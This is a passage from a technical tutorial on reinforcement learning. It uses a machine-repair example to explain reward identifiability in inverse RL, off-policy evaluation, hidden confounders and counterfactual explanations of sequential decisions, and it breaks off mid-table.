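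Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policy and that, apart from rescaling and adding constants, no other change to the reward does so for every set of transition probabilities. Suppose an owner adds a bonus of 5 to the agent's reward for each repair and never subtracts it later. On a machine that wears with probability 0.3, repairing earns the agent an average of 7.0 per step with the bonus, so it repairs, although the owner's average, which excludes the bonus, falls to 5.85. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the result by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

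Shaped rewards that reproduce an agent's past behaviour may predict its behaviour badly when the environment changes, and an observer who has inferred them may not notice the error until then. Suppose the agent's true rewards are 10, 6 and −8, the observer has inferred 11, 6 and −13, and the chance of wear rises from 0.2 to 0.27. Repairing now averages 6.17 under the true rewards, so the agent keeps repairing. Under the inferred rewards it averages 5.90, so the observer expects the agent to stop. The prediction is wrong because the inferred reward of 11 includes an expected bonus of 0.2 × 5, which should have risen with the chance of wear. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this problem with the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do.

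Watching the agent learn may not reveal its goals either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials as its initial action values. The two make the same updates, and for many ways of choosing actions their behaviour is indistinguishable. A learner that gets the shaping rewards on the machine would thus act like one that began with values 5 higher for both actions in the Worn state.

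### Three agents that never repair

Rewards are only one possible explanation of behaviour. Suppose a log shows that an agent always runs the machine when it is Worn. Each of these agents would produce it:

- The impatient agent has the correct rewards and the correct model, but its discount factor is 0.90, which is below the threshold for repairing.
- The repair-averse agent maximises the long-run average and knows the machine, but a repair feels to it like a cost of 15. Repairing would then average (50 − 15)/6 = 5.83.
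- The pessimistic agent also maximises the average and has the correct rewards, but it believes that the chance of wear is 0.3. It expects repairing to average 5.85.

A robust agent that prepares for any chance of wear up to 0.30 would act like the pessimistic one. More data of the same kind can't tell these agents apart, because they take the same action in every state.

The obvious experiment is to lower the repair cost and see when the agent starts repairing. The impatient agent values the extra earnings after a repair at 4 × 0.9/(1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 12.86. Repairing also loses the 6 that a run would have earned, so this agent repairs once the cost is below 6.86. The repair-averse agent adds 7 to the true cost and repairs when the total is below 14, so it starts when the true cost is below 7.00. For the pessimistic agent, repairing at cost c beats earning 6 per step when 10 − 0.3c > 6 × 1.3,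 so it starts when c is below 7.33.

| True cost of a repair | Impatient | Repair-averse | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | run | run | run |
| 7.2 | run | run | repair |
| 6.9 | run | repair | repair |
| 6 | repair | repair | repair |

An experimenter who cut the cost from 8 to 6 in one step would see the agent start repairing but couldn't tell which of the three explanations was right. Lowering the cost in steps of 0.1 would distinguish them, but only if the experimenter knows the form of each explanation. For example, if the repair-averse agent multiplies every repair cost by 15/8 instead of adding 7, it starts repairing once the cost falls below 7.47, before the pessimistic agent does. The numbers also hold only if the agent learns of each new cost and reconsiders.

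### What occasional different choices reveal

If an agent always takes its best action, we learn only which action it ranks first, but if it sometimes takes another, the frequency also shows how close in value it judges the two to be. Cao and colleagues study agents that receive a bonus for keeping their actions random, as in soft actor-critic. In state s, such an agent takes each action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the action's value and λ is the weight of the bonus.

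Even if the observer knows these probabilities exactly, as well as the transitions, λ and the discount factor, the reward is not settled. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v on the states, exactly one reward makes the observed policy π optimal and gives the states the values v:

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Suppose an agent repairs a Worn machine a quarter of the time, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Here are two of the rewards that fit.

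| Assumed values of Good and Worn | Run Good | Run Worn | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −0.29 | −1.39 |
| 20 and 0 | 5.6 | −0.29 | −19.39 |

In the top row, the agent mildly dislikes repairs and gains nothing from a Good machine. In the bottom row, it strongly dislikes repairs but gains a lot from the Good machine that follows. It behaves the same way in both because its behaviour depends only on the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, so an observer can't separate the two. The machine has three rewards and the log supplies one probability, which leaves one free number for each state.

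The top row also fits every other discount factor. If both states have a value of 0, discounting those values makes no difference, so the agent repairs a quarter of the time whether γ is 0.1 or 0.99. The economist John Rust, who had modelled a maintenance superintendent's decisions about when to replace bus engines, later showed that in general, choices alone do not identify the discount factor. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar then described the kind of extra assumption that would identify it. One such assumption is that two situations pay the same now but lead to different futures, as when two repairs cost the same but one lasts longer. The strength of the agent's preference for the longer-lasting repair depends on its patience.

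### Comparing several agents or environments

Cao and colleagues show that a second agent can remove most of the ambiguity if it has the same reward but a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. In the machine example, a second agent with γ = 0.5 would also repair a quarter of the time if the top row of the table is right, but less than once in a million opportunities if the bottom row is right, because it discounts the later benefits of repair too heavily.

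The theorem identifies the reward up to an added constant, provided that the two problems differ enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to check whether they do. The observer writes one equation for each state-action pair, with the two agents' state values as the unknowns. For n states, 2n − 1 of the equations must be independent. The machine has three state-action pairs, so all three of its equations must be independent. They are whenever the discount factors or the chances of wear differ between the two problems.

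Both results require that the agents share a reward and randomise in the assumed way, and that the discount factors and λ are known. Small errors in the estimated probabilities can also cause large errors in the inferred reward if the two problems are nearly alike.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. The machine's warning light is one example. The agent's reward might depend on whether the light is on, but the agent can't influence the light, so that part of the reward never affects its choices. Weather and market prices are common examples in real decisions.

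Analysts can often predict behaviour without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies regardless of that choice. The model had 400 states. Observing the firm under two levels of volatility gave 552 independent equations, but identifying the reward required 799. Yet every reward that fitted both cases also predicted the firm's behaviour at a third, much higher volatility. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment), they could recover the weights exactly. This result depended heavily on that assumption, which was true by construction in the simulation.

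A deadline can replace the second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that, when the reward stays the same over time and the agent knows when the task ends, an observer can identify the reward up to a constant from one agent's changing behaviour. This requires the agent to randomise, the observer to know the final payoff, and the actions to affect the future in sufficiently varied ways. Even an agent that never randomises reveals more about its rewards near a deadline. An undiscounted agent with the correct rewards repairs a Worn machine only if at least seven steps remain. An observer who knows that running earns 10 or 6 can infer from this switching point that the agent's penalty for a repair is between 7.45 and 8.76. Without a deadline, the observer could only have learned that the penalty is at most 14.

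*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) removes the need to know a discount factor by assuming that the agent maximises its long-run average reward. The method looks for a reward whose best randomised policy matches the agent's average behaviour on chosen features, such as how often it repairs. The proof of the algorithm's convergence rate assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, which is false for the "never repair" policy on the machine. Fast convergence also doesn't show that the agent maximises average reward. An average-reward explanation of the impatient agent's behaviour would require a repair cost of at least 14, when the real cause is the agent's discount factor.

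Amin and Singh let the experimenter choose the environments. They treat rewards that differ only by rescaling or a constant as the same incentives in different units, but other ambiguities about the agent's rewards may disappear in a new environment. In one of their mazes, an agent walks to square x by a route that passes through square y. It might want to reach only x, or it might want to reach y as well, and moving the walls shows which.

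If the experimenter can set any transition probabilities, a short series of choices is enough to infer the agent's goals. The experimenter first finds the agent's favourite and least favourite states by offering pairs of states and keeping the winners or losers. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter finds the odds at which the agent switches by repeatedly halving the range they could lie in. For 100 states and a precision of one hundredth of the reward range, this takes about 20 experiments, because each one tests many states at once. The method assumes that rewards depend only on the state. It also assumes that the agent acts optimally in every new environment, which is a strong assumption for an agent that has just entered an unfamiliar maze.

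### Separating goals from mistakes

All these theorems assume some rule that connects the agent's rewards to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer has to infer that rule too. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns a reward into a policy. Many pairs then produce the same policy. For the agent that never repairs, they include:

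- a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for running a Worn machine and 0 for repairing it
- a planner that always picks the worst policy, with the machine's true rewards of 10, 6 and −8
- a planner that ignores rewards and always runs the machine, with any reward at all.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Each of these odd pairs takes only slightly longer to describe than the policy itself. The explanation we would normally accept for a person includes what the person wants and how they go wrong. That is more information than the policy contains, so the description is likely to be longer. A preference for short descriptions can therefore favour the wrong pairs.

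Two pairs of planner and reward that produce the same actions in every situation also give the same predictions, so an observer who only wants to forecast the agent can use either. But the choice matters to someone who wants to help the agent, because an assistant who accepts the perfect planner would leave the machine Worn, while one who accepts the planner that picks the worst policy would repair it.

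Another reply is that weak assumptions may be enough. An observer could watch the agent in a task whose rewards nobody disputes, such as choosing between two sums of money, measure how often it errs, and assume it errs in the same way elsewhere. This assumption is reasonable for similar tasks, but an agent can be good at comparing payments and bad at estimating wear.

An investigator can examine a software agent's code and training reward as well as its behaviour. But a correct training reward doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. The greedy learner that got stuck at 6 per step received the right rewards, but one poor early estimate kept it from repairing. An observer who assumed it acted optimally would wrongly conclude that it disliked repairs.

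Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion seems right when the observer has only the agent's behaviour, and more logs will not change that. The observer can still infer goals, but should report the inferred reward together with the assumption made about the agent's mistakes, because the reward depends on that assumption.

### Questioning the policy

A log contains only the situations that arose. For example, the log of an agent that never makes repairs mostly shows the same choice repeated. An observer with a working copy of the policy can test it in any state, including states the agent never reached, and see which action it gives.

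This is of limited help with the three agents. If their policies take only the machine's condition as input, every query about a Worn machine returns "run". The observer can't ask what the agent would do if repairs cost 7.2, because the policy has no input for the cost. To find out, the observer would need the procedure that produced the policy, or an agent general enough to accept new tasks.

Querying a general agent can reveal much about its beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model. This method derives a model from a policy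 and a goal.

An observer can offer the agent two goals and see which one it pursues. Suppose one goal is at most 24 wears in the next 100 runs of a Good machine, and the other is at least 25. An agent that puts the chance of wear at 0.2 should choose the lower range, which it expects to achieve about 87% of the time. The pessimistic agent, which puts the chance at 0.3, should choose the higher range. Repeating the test with higher or lower dividing lines would narrow down the agent's estimate.

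The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not choose randomly, and that the world has finitely many states, each of which the agent can reach from any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden states and random agents, but finds that estimates from random agents are less accurate. Both results guarantee an accurate model only for agents that perform well. The pessimistic agent's answers would reveal its wrong belief, which an investigator of its behaviour needs to know. But the method can't reveal the agent's own goal, because the observer has to supply the goals.

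### Choosing a test

When a log fits several explanations, a practical way forward is to look for a situation in which they predict different actions.

1. List the rival explanations. Include different rewards, beliefs and discount factors, as well as mistakes and gaps in the log, such as a repair crew that was never free.
2. Work out what each one predicts in every situation that the observer could create.
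3. Pick a test in which the predictions differ by a wide margin, so that small errors in the assumptions don't change them.
4. Run the test, drop the explanations that fail and repeat.

Amin and Singh automate the choice of test by picking the environment that is sure to eliminate the largest share of the remaining candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. They prove that this method needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan. They tried it on simulated mazes of 100 squares with rewards between 0 and 10. In the best analysis of a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward still averaged more than 5.

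The observer can stop once the remaining explanations lead to the same or nearly the same decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much loss the remaining ambiguity could cause. They find the largest loss for each possible decision under any reward that fits the data, then choose the decision with the smallest such loss.

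Suppose an assistant takes over from an owner who maximized average reward and never repaired the machine. An observer can infer only that a repair would have reduced the owner's reward by between 14 and 50. The price of a repair then drops by 3, so the reduction is now between 11 and 47. Repairing could lose the owner as much as 5.5 per step, while leaving the machine alone could lose at most 0.5, so the assistant should choose the second of these two policies. If 0.5 per step is too much to risk, the assistant needs more evidence about the owner's wishes.

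Two tests tell the three agents apart better than small price cuts do. The first is to show the agent reliable records of thousands of runs, a fifth of which caused wear. The pessimistic agent should start repairing, and the others have no reason to change. The second is to offer a more durable machine, which earns only 8 per step when Good but wears with probability 0.05. The agent knows these figures, and everything else stays the same. A repair now brings in 2 extra per step for 20 steps on average. The impatient agent values this at only 12.4, less than the 14 it gives up, so it still doesn't repair. The repair-averse agent expects (160 − 15)/21 = 6.90 per step from repairing, more than the 6 it gets from a worn machine, so it repairs.

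| Test | Impatient | Repair-averse | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show records of the true chance of wear | run | run | repair |
| Offer the more durable machine | run | repair | repair |

The two agents' switching points are much farther apart on the durable machine. The impatient and repair-averse agents switched at repair costs of 6.86 and 7.00 on the original machine, but they switch at about 6.4 and 27 on the durable one. The observer can therefore tell them apart without a precise estimate of how impatient or repair-averse they are. If the agent starts repairing after seeing the records but refuses to repair the durable machine, none of the three explanations fits, and the observer has to return to the first step and look for another that is missing from the list.

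## Estimating from a log what other actions would have led to

An owner may care less about why an agent left a Worn machine alone than about how much reward that lost. The owner can ask how another policy, such as always repairing, would have done on average, or what would have happened on a single day if the agent had acted differently. The owner can answer the first question from a log with enough variety in it, but the second is harder, and often no log, however long, is enough to answer it.

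### Importance weighting

Off-policy evaluation means estimating the average reward of one policy from the log of another. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, describe it as useful in fields such as medicine, where trying a new policy can be costly or risky.

Suppose the log comes from an agent that repairs a Worn machine with probability 0.1. Over the long term, the agent runs a Good machine in 1/3 of its steps, runs a Worn one in 3/5 and repairs in 1/15, for an average reward of 6.4 per step. The owner wants to know what "always repair" would earn, without trying it or knowing the chance of wear.

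Importance weighting multiplies each logged sequence's contribution by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The machine's transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The weight is then the product, over all steps, of the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's. This ratio is 1 for running a Good machine, 1/0.1 = 10 for a repair and 0 for running a Worn machine. A sequence with three repairs in which a Worn machine is never run has a weight of 1,000. Running a Worn machine even once makes the weight 0.

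The resulting estimate is right on average but too unstable to use over long runs. About 17% of ten-step logs that start with a Good machine contain no Worn run and so keep a positive weight. Among 100-step logs, about one in 200 million does. The average weight is always 1, so those few have enormous weights. The average squared weight, which largely determines how unstable the estimate is, is about 370 after ten steps and 10²⁷ after 100. Liu and colleagues call this the "curse of horizon". Dividing by the sum of the weights helps somewhat, as does weighting each reward only by the steps up to it, but the growth generally remains exponential.

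### Weighting by long-run frequencies

A long-run average depends only on how often each state and action occur. Liu and colleagues therefore weight single steps rather than whole runs, by the ratio of long-run frequencies under the two policies.

| State and action | Frequency in the log | Frequency under "always repair" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, run | 1/3 | 5/6 | 2.5 |
| Worn, run | 3/5 | 0 | 0 |
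| Worn, repair | 1/15 | 1/6 | 2.5 |

The weighted average reward is (1/3)(2.5)(10) + (1/15)(2.5)(−8) = 7, the gain of always repairing. No weight exceeds 2.5, however long the log.

In this case, weighting amounts to crossing out the Worn runs and averaging the remaining lines. Running a Worn machine leaves it Worn, so the remaining lines look exactly like the log of an agent that always repairs. About 400 lines of a 1,000-step log remain, and their average estimates the gain with a standard error of about 0.27. Crossing out lines isn't enough for most other policies. Evaluating the coin-flipper from the same log requires weights of 2.14, 0.24 and 2.14.

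The table uses the frequencies under "always repair", which the analyst doesn't know. Liu and colleagues recover the weights from the log by writing each one as a state ratio, w(s), times the action ratio, β(a | s). In the long run, the new policy must enter each state as often as it occupies it, so w(s′) equals the average of w(s)β(a | s) over the logged steps that led to s′. Nine-tenths of the steps that led to a Worn machine were runs of a Worn machine, for which β is 0, and the rest were runs of a Good machine, for which β is 1. So w(Worn) is a tenth of w(Good). The state ratios must average 1 over the log, which gives 2.5 for Good and 0.25 for Worn. A repair then has a weight of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, as in the table.

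With thousands of states, the log has too few arrivals in each one to average. The method then looks for a function w that makes

w(s)β(a | s) − w(s′)

average close to zero over the log, even after multiplication by any function of s′ from a large set.

### Combining weights with value estimates

An analyst can also avoid weights by using fitted Q-evaluation, which fits the new policy's action values to the log. According to *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this method can be badly biased where the log covers states and actions poorly.

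Doubly robust estimators use both weights and values. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an early version, which uses an approximate model to make importance weighting less variable. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) and *Batch Policy Learning in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2020) give versions for the long-run average. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, write the estimate as

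Σ w(s)β(a | s)[r + V(s′) − Q(s, a)] / Σ w(s)β(a | s),

where the sums run over the log, and Q and V are the estimated action and state values under the new policy, measured relative to its gain.

For "always repair", the correct values are 0 for a Good machine and −15 for a Worn one. The bracket then averages 7 both for running a Good machine and for a repair, so wrong weights do not affect the estimate. If the analyst instead sets the value of a Worn machine to −5, the bracket averages 9 for a Good run and −3 for a repair, but the correct weights of 5/6 and 1/6 still give 7. If the analyst also gets the weights wrong, using 2/3 and 1/3, the estimate is 5. Halving both mistakes gives 6.5, which cuts the error from 2 to 0.5 because the two mistakes multiply. The estimate can therefore be good even when the values and the weights are both mediocre.

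### What the log has to cover

All these methods need overlap, meaning that the logged policy sometimes took the actions being evaluated. If the agent never repaired, the ratio for a repair divides by zero, and the log contains no repairs to apply it to. The log is then equally consistent with a repair that costs 8 and always works and one that costs 80 and always fails.

A log can also contain too few relevant steps even when overlap holds. If the agent repaired a Worn machine once in a thousand opportunities, a 1,000-step log would contain about one repair and five runs of a Good machine, and the estimate for "always repair" would use only those six lines.

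Mehrabi and Wager study cases where some states are rare in the log but common under the new policy. One of their examples is a queue in which the new policy brings in more customers. In a standard model, the queue has n people with probability (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, where ρ is the load. If the load is 0.5 in the log and 0.6 under the new policy, a queue of 20 gets a weight of 31. If the new load is 0.8, the weight is about 4,800, and it keeps growing with the length of the queue, so one long queue in the log could determine the whole estimate.

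Mehrabi and Wager cap the weights at a level that depends on the amount of data. This introduces some bias but prevents a few steps from dominating the estimate. If the average squared weight is finite, which in the queue requires a new load below about 0.71, the error still shrinks like 1/√T over T steps. Otherwise it shrinks more slowly, though they prove that no estimator can do better across a broad class of problems.

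Finding a good policy from a log requires wider coverage than evaluating a given one. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, show that the log must include states that are transient under the best policy. Their example has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives none. Each state has a "stay" action and a "leave" action. Leaving succeeds with probability 1/m in the rewarding state and 1/T in the other. The best policy stays in the rewarding state, so the other state is transient.

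Suppose the log has m samples of each action in the rewarding state and T samples of each in the other. There is about a 14% chance that no sample shows a successful departure, so "stay" and "leave" look identical in both states. A learner that guesses then has a one-in-four chance of choosing to leave the rewarding state and stay in the other, which gives a gain of 0. Increasing m doesn't reduce this risk, because the log still contains too little information about how to return to the rewarding state.

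Zurek and colleagues prove that the log needs only a fixed number of samples from each transient state, up to a logarithmic factor, however small an error the learner aims for. That number grows with the square of the time the best policy takes to reach a central state. Their algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it lowers its value estimates for actions with few samples, so it avoids relying on parts of the model that the log barely covers.

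### Hidden causes

Weighting also fails if the log omits a confounder, something that influenced both the agent's choice and the result. Suppose a repair costs 8 when the spare part is in stock and 28 when it isn't, and the part is in stock on a random half of all days. An operator checks the shelf and repairs a Worn machine only when the part is there, but the log doesn't record whether the part was in stock.

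This log looks the same as the coin-flipper's. Half the Worn steps are repairs, every logged repair costs 8, and weighting gives 7 for "always repair". But an agent that repaired every Worn machine regardless of stock would pay 18 per repair on average and earn (50 − 18)/6 = 5.33 per step, less than if it never repaired. No test of the log can reveal the problem. The log would pass even a test of the Markov property, because each day's stock is independent of the previous day's.

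Without more data, the owner can still calculate bounds on the gain from always repairing. The log records what repairs cost in the half of cases where the operator chose to repair. Suppose the owner knows only that a repair in the other half would have cost between 0 and 28. The average cost of repairing every time is then between 4 and 18, and the gain is between 5.33 and 7.67. If the operator had repaired only a tenth of the time, the bounds on the gain would widen to 4 and 8.2. Both ranges include 6, the gain from never repairing, so the owner can't tell from either log which policy is better.

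The bounds are narrower if the hidden cause has limited influence on the choice. Suppose the operator repairs on three-quarters of the days when the part is in stock and on a quarter of the other days. The logged repairs then cost 13 on average, and ordinary weighting gives a gain of 6.17, which is still too high. An analyst who knows that the probability of repair was always between 1/4 and 3/4 can let each logged repair stand for between 4/3 and 4 Worn steps. This gives an average cost between 11.3 and 18, and a gain between 5.33 and 6.44.

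Choosing actions at random, with known probabilities that depend only on logged variables, removes the confounding. Mehrabi and Wager assume the log was collected this way. We can also rule out confounding for a software agent if the log holds everything the policy received and nobody overrode the agent's choices.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, built an example in which standard estimates rank two policies in the wrong order. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, under a near-optimal policy that had access to every variable and chose a random alternative action 5% of the time. They then deleted blood glucose and diabetes from the log, fitted an MDP to the remaining data and computed its best policy. Importance weighting and simulation from the fitted model both rated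 the new policy above the original, but it did worse when they ran it in the full simulator. They designed the example to produce this result, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how often they do. The limited sample may also have contributed.

### What would have happened on one occasion

A question about one occasion requires more than transition probabilities. A structural causal model computes the next state with a fixed function:

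next state = f(state, action, noise).

The noise stands for everything else that affected the outcome, and its distribution doesn't depend on the action. To answer a counterfactual question, we work out which values of the noise fit what happened, change the action, and apply f again with the same noise.

Sometimes the ordinary model is enough. In the ten-line log, the agent ran a Worn machine at step 7 and repaired it at step 8, and steps 7 to 10 brought in 18. Suppose it had instead repaired the machine at step 7 and, from then on, repaired it as soon as it was Worn. It would have received a reward of −8 at step 7 and run a Good machine at step 8. The logged repair at step 8 gives no information about whether that run would have caused wear, so the chance of wear is the usual 0.2. If the machine had stayed Good, the run at step 9 would have gone as it did in the log, without wear, and the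 four steps would have brought in 22. If the machine had worn at step 8, the agent would have repaired it at step 9, for a total of 4.

Repairing at step 7 would therefore have earned 4 more with probability 0.8 and 14 less with probability 0.2, or 0.4 more on average. This is lower than the action gap of 1 because we know the machine didn't wear at step 9, which was lucky for the agent.

Estimating what another action would have led to is harder when both actions have uncertain results. For example, the machine might also have a gentle setting, on which a Good machine earns 8 instead of 10 and wears with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2. One day the agent used the normal setting and the machine wore. Would it also have worn on the gentle setting?

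If the noise is independent for the two settings, wear on the normal setting gives no information about the gentle one, so the probability that the gentle run would also have worn the machine is 0.1. The noise could also be shared. Suppose a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 each day, and the normal run wears the machine if the number is below 0.2 and the gentle run if it is below 0.1. Then half the days that are bad for the normal setting are also bad for the gentle one, and the probability is 0.5. If the gentle run instead wears the machine only when the number is above 0.9, perhaps because some parts wear faster at low speed, the probability is 0. In general, it can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

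All these mechanisms produce identical data. Each day has only one run, so the log can show how often each setting causes wear but not what both settings would have done on the same day. Randomising the settings or keeping a longer log doesn't help, but a different kind of record might. For example, if an inspector found a cracked belt that would have failed at any speed, part of the noise would be known for that day.

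The choice of mechanism matters when we assign credit to particular days. Under the current best policy, a worn machine is worth 15 less than a Good one, so switching to the gentle setting loses 2 but gains 15 whenever it prevents wear.

| Noise for the two settings | Chance that the gentle run would also have worn the machine | Effect of switching on a day with wear | Effect of switching on a day without wear | Average effect |
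|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1 | +11.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Shared | 0.5 | +5.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Opposed | 0 | +13 | −3.9 | −0.5 |

The average is the same in every row, and its size equals the action gap of the gentle setting. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that the difference in expected reward between two policies is the average of the counterfactual differences over logged episodes. How much each episode contributes to that average depends on the causal model.

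### The Gumbel-max assumption

One common assumption, monotonicity, is that an action that makes an outcome less likely overall never causes it when the other action would have prevented it. For the machine, this means the gentle setting never causes wear that the normal setting would have avoided, which gives 0.5.

Monotonicity covers two outcomes, and Oberst and Sontag wanted a rule for more than two. In one of their examples, the logged action leads to four states with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. Another action leads to the same states with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Suppose the logged action led to the second state. Under one mechanism that fits these probabilities, the other action would have led to the third state. This is odd because the other action makes the third state less likely than the logged action does, and leaves the second equally likely.

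Their condition, counterfactual stability, excludes this. It lets the outcome change to another state only if the new action multiplies that state's probability by a larger factor than the probability of the state that occurred. Here it allows only the second and fourth states. With two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity.

A Gumbel-max model meets the condition. It gives each possible next state a score, the logarithm of its probability plus a random number −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The state with the highest score occurs. To estimate what another action would have led to, the analyst draws many sets of random numbers and keeps those in which the logged state has the highest score. The analyst then recomputes the scores from the same random numbers, using the other action's probabilities, and sees which state has the highest score. In the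 four-state example, the second state would have occurred again with probability 0.77 and the fourth with probability 0.23.

The model is convenient because it can reproduce any discrete probabilities, but data can't confirm it. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge this and leave open whether other models meet the same condition. For the machine, 0.5 is a sensible answer if wear comes from stress that both settings share, but it is wrong if low speed causes damage of its own.

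They used the method to find out why the fitted model overrated their sepsis policy. It flagged the 10% of logged patients who died but who, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data and had learned that stopping treatment when the other vital signs are normal usually leads to discharge. This is a good use of counterfactuals because the reviewer checks the model's prediction against the patient's full record instead of assuming it is right.

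### Searching for better action sequences

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best sequence of actions that differs from the logged one in at most k steps. They use a Gumbel-max model and include the number of changes made so far in the state, so they can find this sequence efficiently by working backwards from the last step.

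They applied the method to 73 patients in therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity and the action was one of 11 discussion themes. For most patients, the best alternative would have improved the outcome only modestly, but for 20% of patients it would have done so by more than 3%. With three changes allowed, one patient's outcome would have improved by 9.5%. The alternatives replaced some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on changing behaviour, especially when the patient's depression began to worsen. A clinical psychology researcher who had worked on the original trial found this sensible.

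Tsirtsis and colleagues take the small improvements to mean that most therapists chose almost optimally. Other possible explanations are that the themes made little difference, or that 73 patients were too few to estimate the effects of 11 themes at five levels of severity. Therapists presumably also chose themes in response to things the severity score missed, which would confound the estimates.

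*Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) extends the search to measurements such as blood pressure. Its model predicts the next value as a centre plus a scale times the noise, so the noise can be calculated exactly from the logged value. If the centre was 70, the scale was 5 and the reading was 75, the noise was 1. Had another dose given a centre of 80 and a scale of 4, the reading would have been 84. Any two models of this form that give the same transition probabilities also give the same counterfactuals. But the form itself is an assumption, and the paper notes that a broader class of models doesn't have this property.

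The continuous problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for the general case is unlikely to exist. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez therefore use a search guided by upper bounds on the reward still to come. On records of 15,992 sepsis patients, with three changes allowed, the median improvement in a score of organ failure was 5%. They suggest that experts review the 176 cases, about 1%, where the improvement was at least 15%. They assume no hidden confounders, which is a strong assumption in intensive care, where doctors see much more than the recorded variables.

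In both studies, the search can find an improvement even when nobody made a mistake. It can always return the logged sequence, so the best alternative is never worse than what happened. It also uses hindsight about which actions turned out badly. The gentle setting would have been better on every kind of day with wear in the table above, but an agent that chose the normal setting was right each time, because it couldn't know in advance which days would have wear. The average effect given what the agent knew is a better guide to the quality of a decision than the counterfactual for one day.

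### Why a better action doesn't explain the choice

Suppose the impatient, repair-averse and pessimistic agents each repaired a Worn machine at random one time in ten and otherwise ran it. Their logs would have the same long-run frequencies, and off-policy evaluation would give 7 per step for "always repair" from each log. The owner would learn that each agent's habit earns 0.6 less per step than always repairing, but not which of the three agents produced the log.

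Counterfactuals about the machine leave out the agent's reason for acting. In the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues use, one equation produces the next state and another produces the action from the current state and some noise. To calculate what a repair would have led to, we replace the second equation with "repair", which removes the agent's decision rule. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore distinguish their work from research that explains an agent's choices. Such an explanation has to keep the decision rule and change its inputs, which requires access to the agent or a model of how it decides.

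## Explaining one action with access to the agent's model

An investigator who has the agent's planner, policy or value estimates can examine the calculation behind an action instead of guessing at it from the log. Suppose an agent has just repaired a Worn machine and the owner asks why. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) divide answering into four steps: specify the question, find the causes, select a few of them and present them in a form that people understand. Specifying the question means naming an alternative, because "why did it repair?" usually means "why did it repair rather than run the machine?"

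### Repairing rather than running

The optimality equation answers that question. Repairing earns −8 now instead of 6, which is 14 less. But it leaves the machine Good instead of Worn, which is worth 15 later, so repairing now is better by 1. The 15 is the sum of two losses the agent would take if it ran the machine now and repaired it at the next step. It would still lose 8 on the repair, and it would lose the average reward of 7 because the machine would become Good one step later.

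The 15 assumes that an agent that runs the machine now will repair it at the next step. If the owner wants to know why the agent repairs the machine at all, the answer is that always repairing averages 7 per step and never repairing averages 6. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that explaining a series of decisions raises problems that don't arise with single decisions. The dependence of the 15 on the agent's next action is one of these problems.

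The same comparison separates the three agents that never repair, whose actions on the original machine were identical.

| Agent | Cost of repairing now | Benefit later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average, with the correct model | 14 | 15 | repair |
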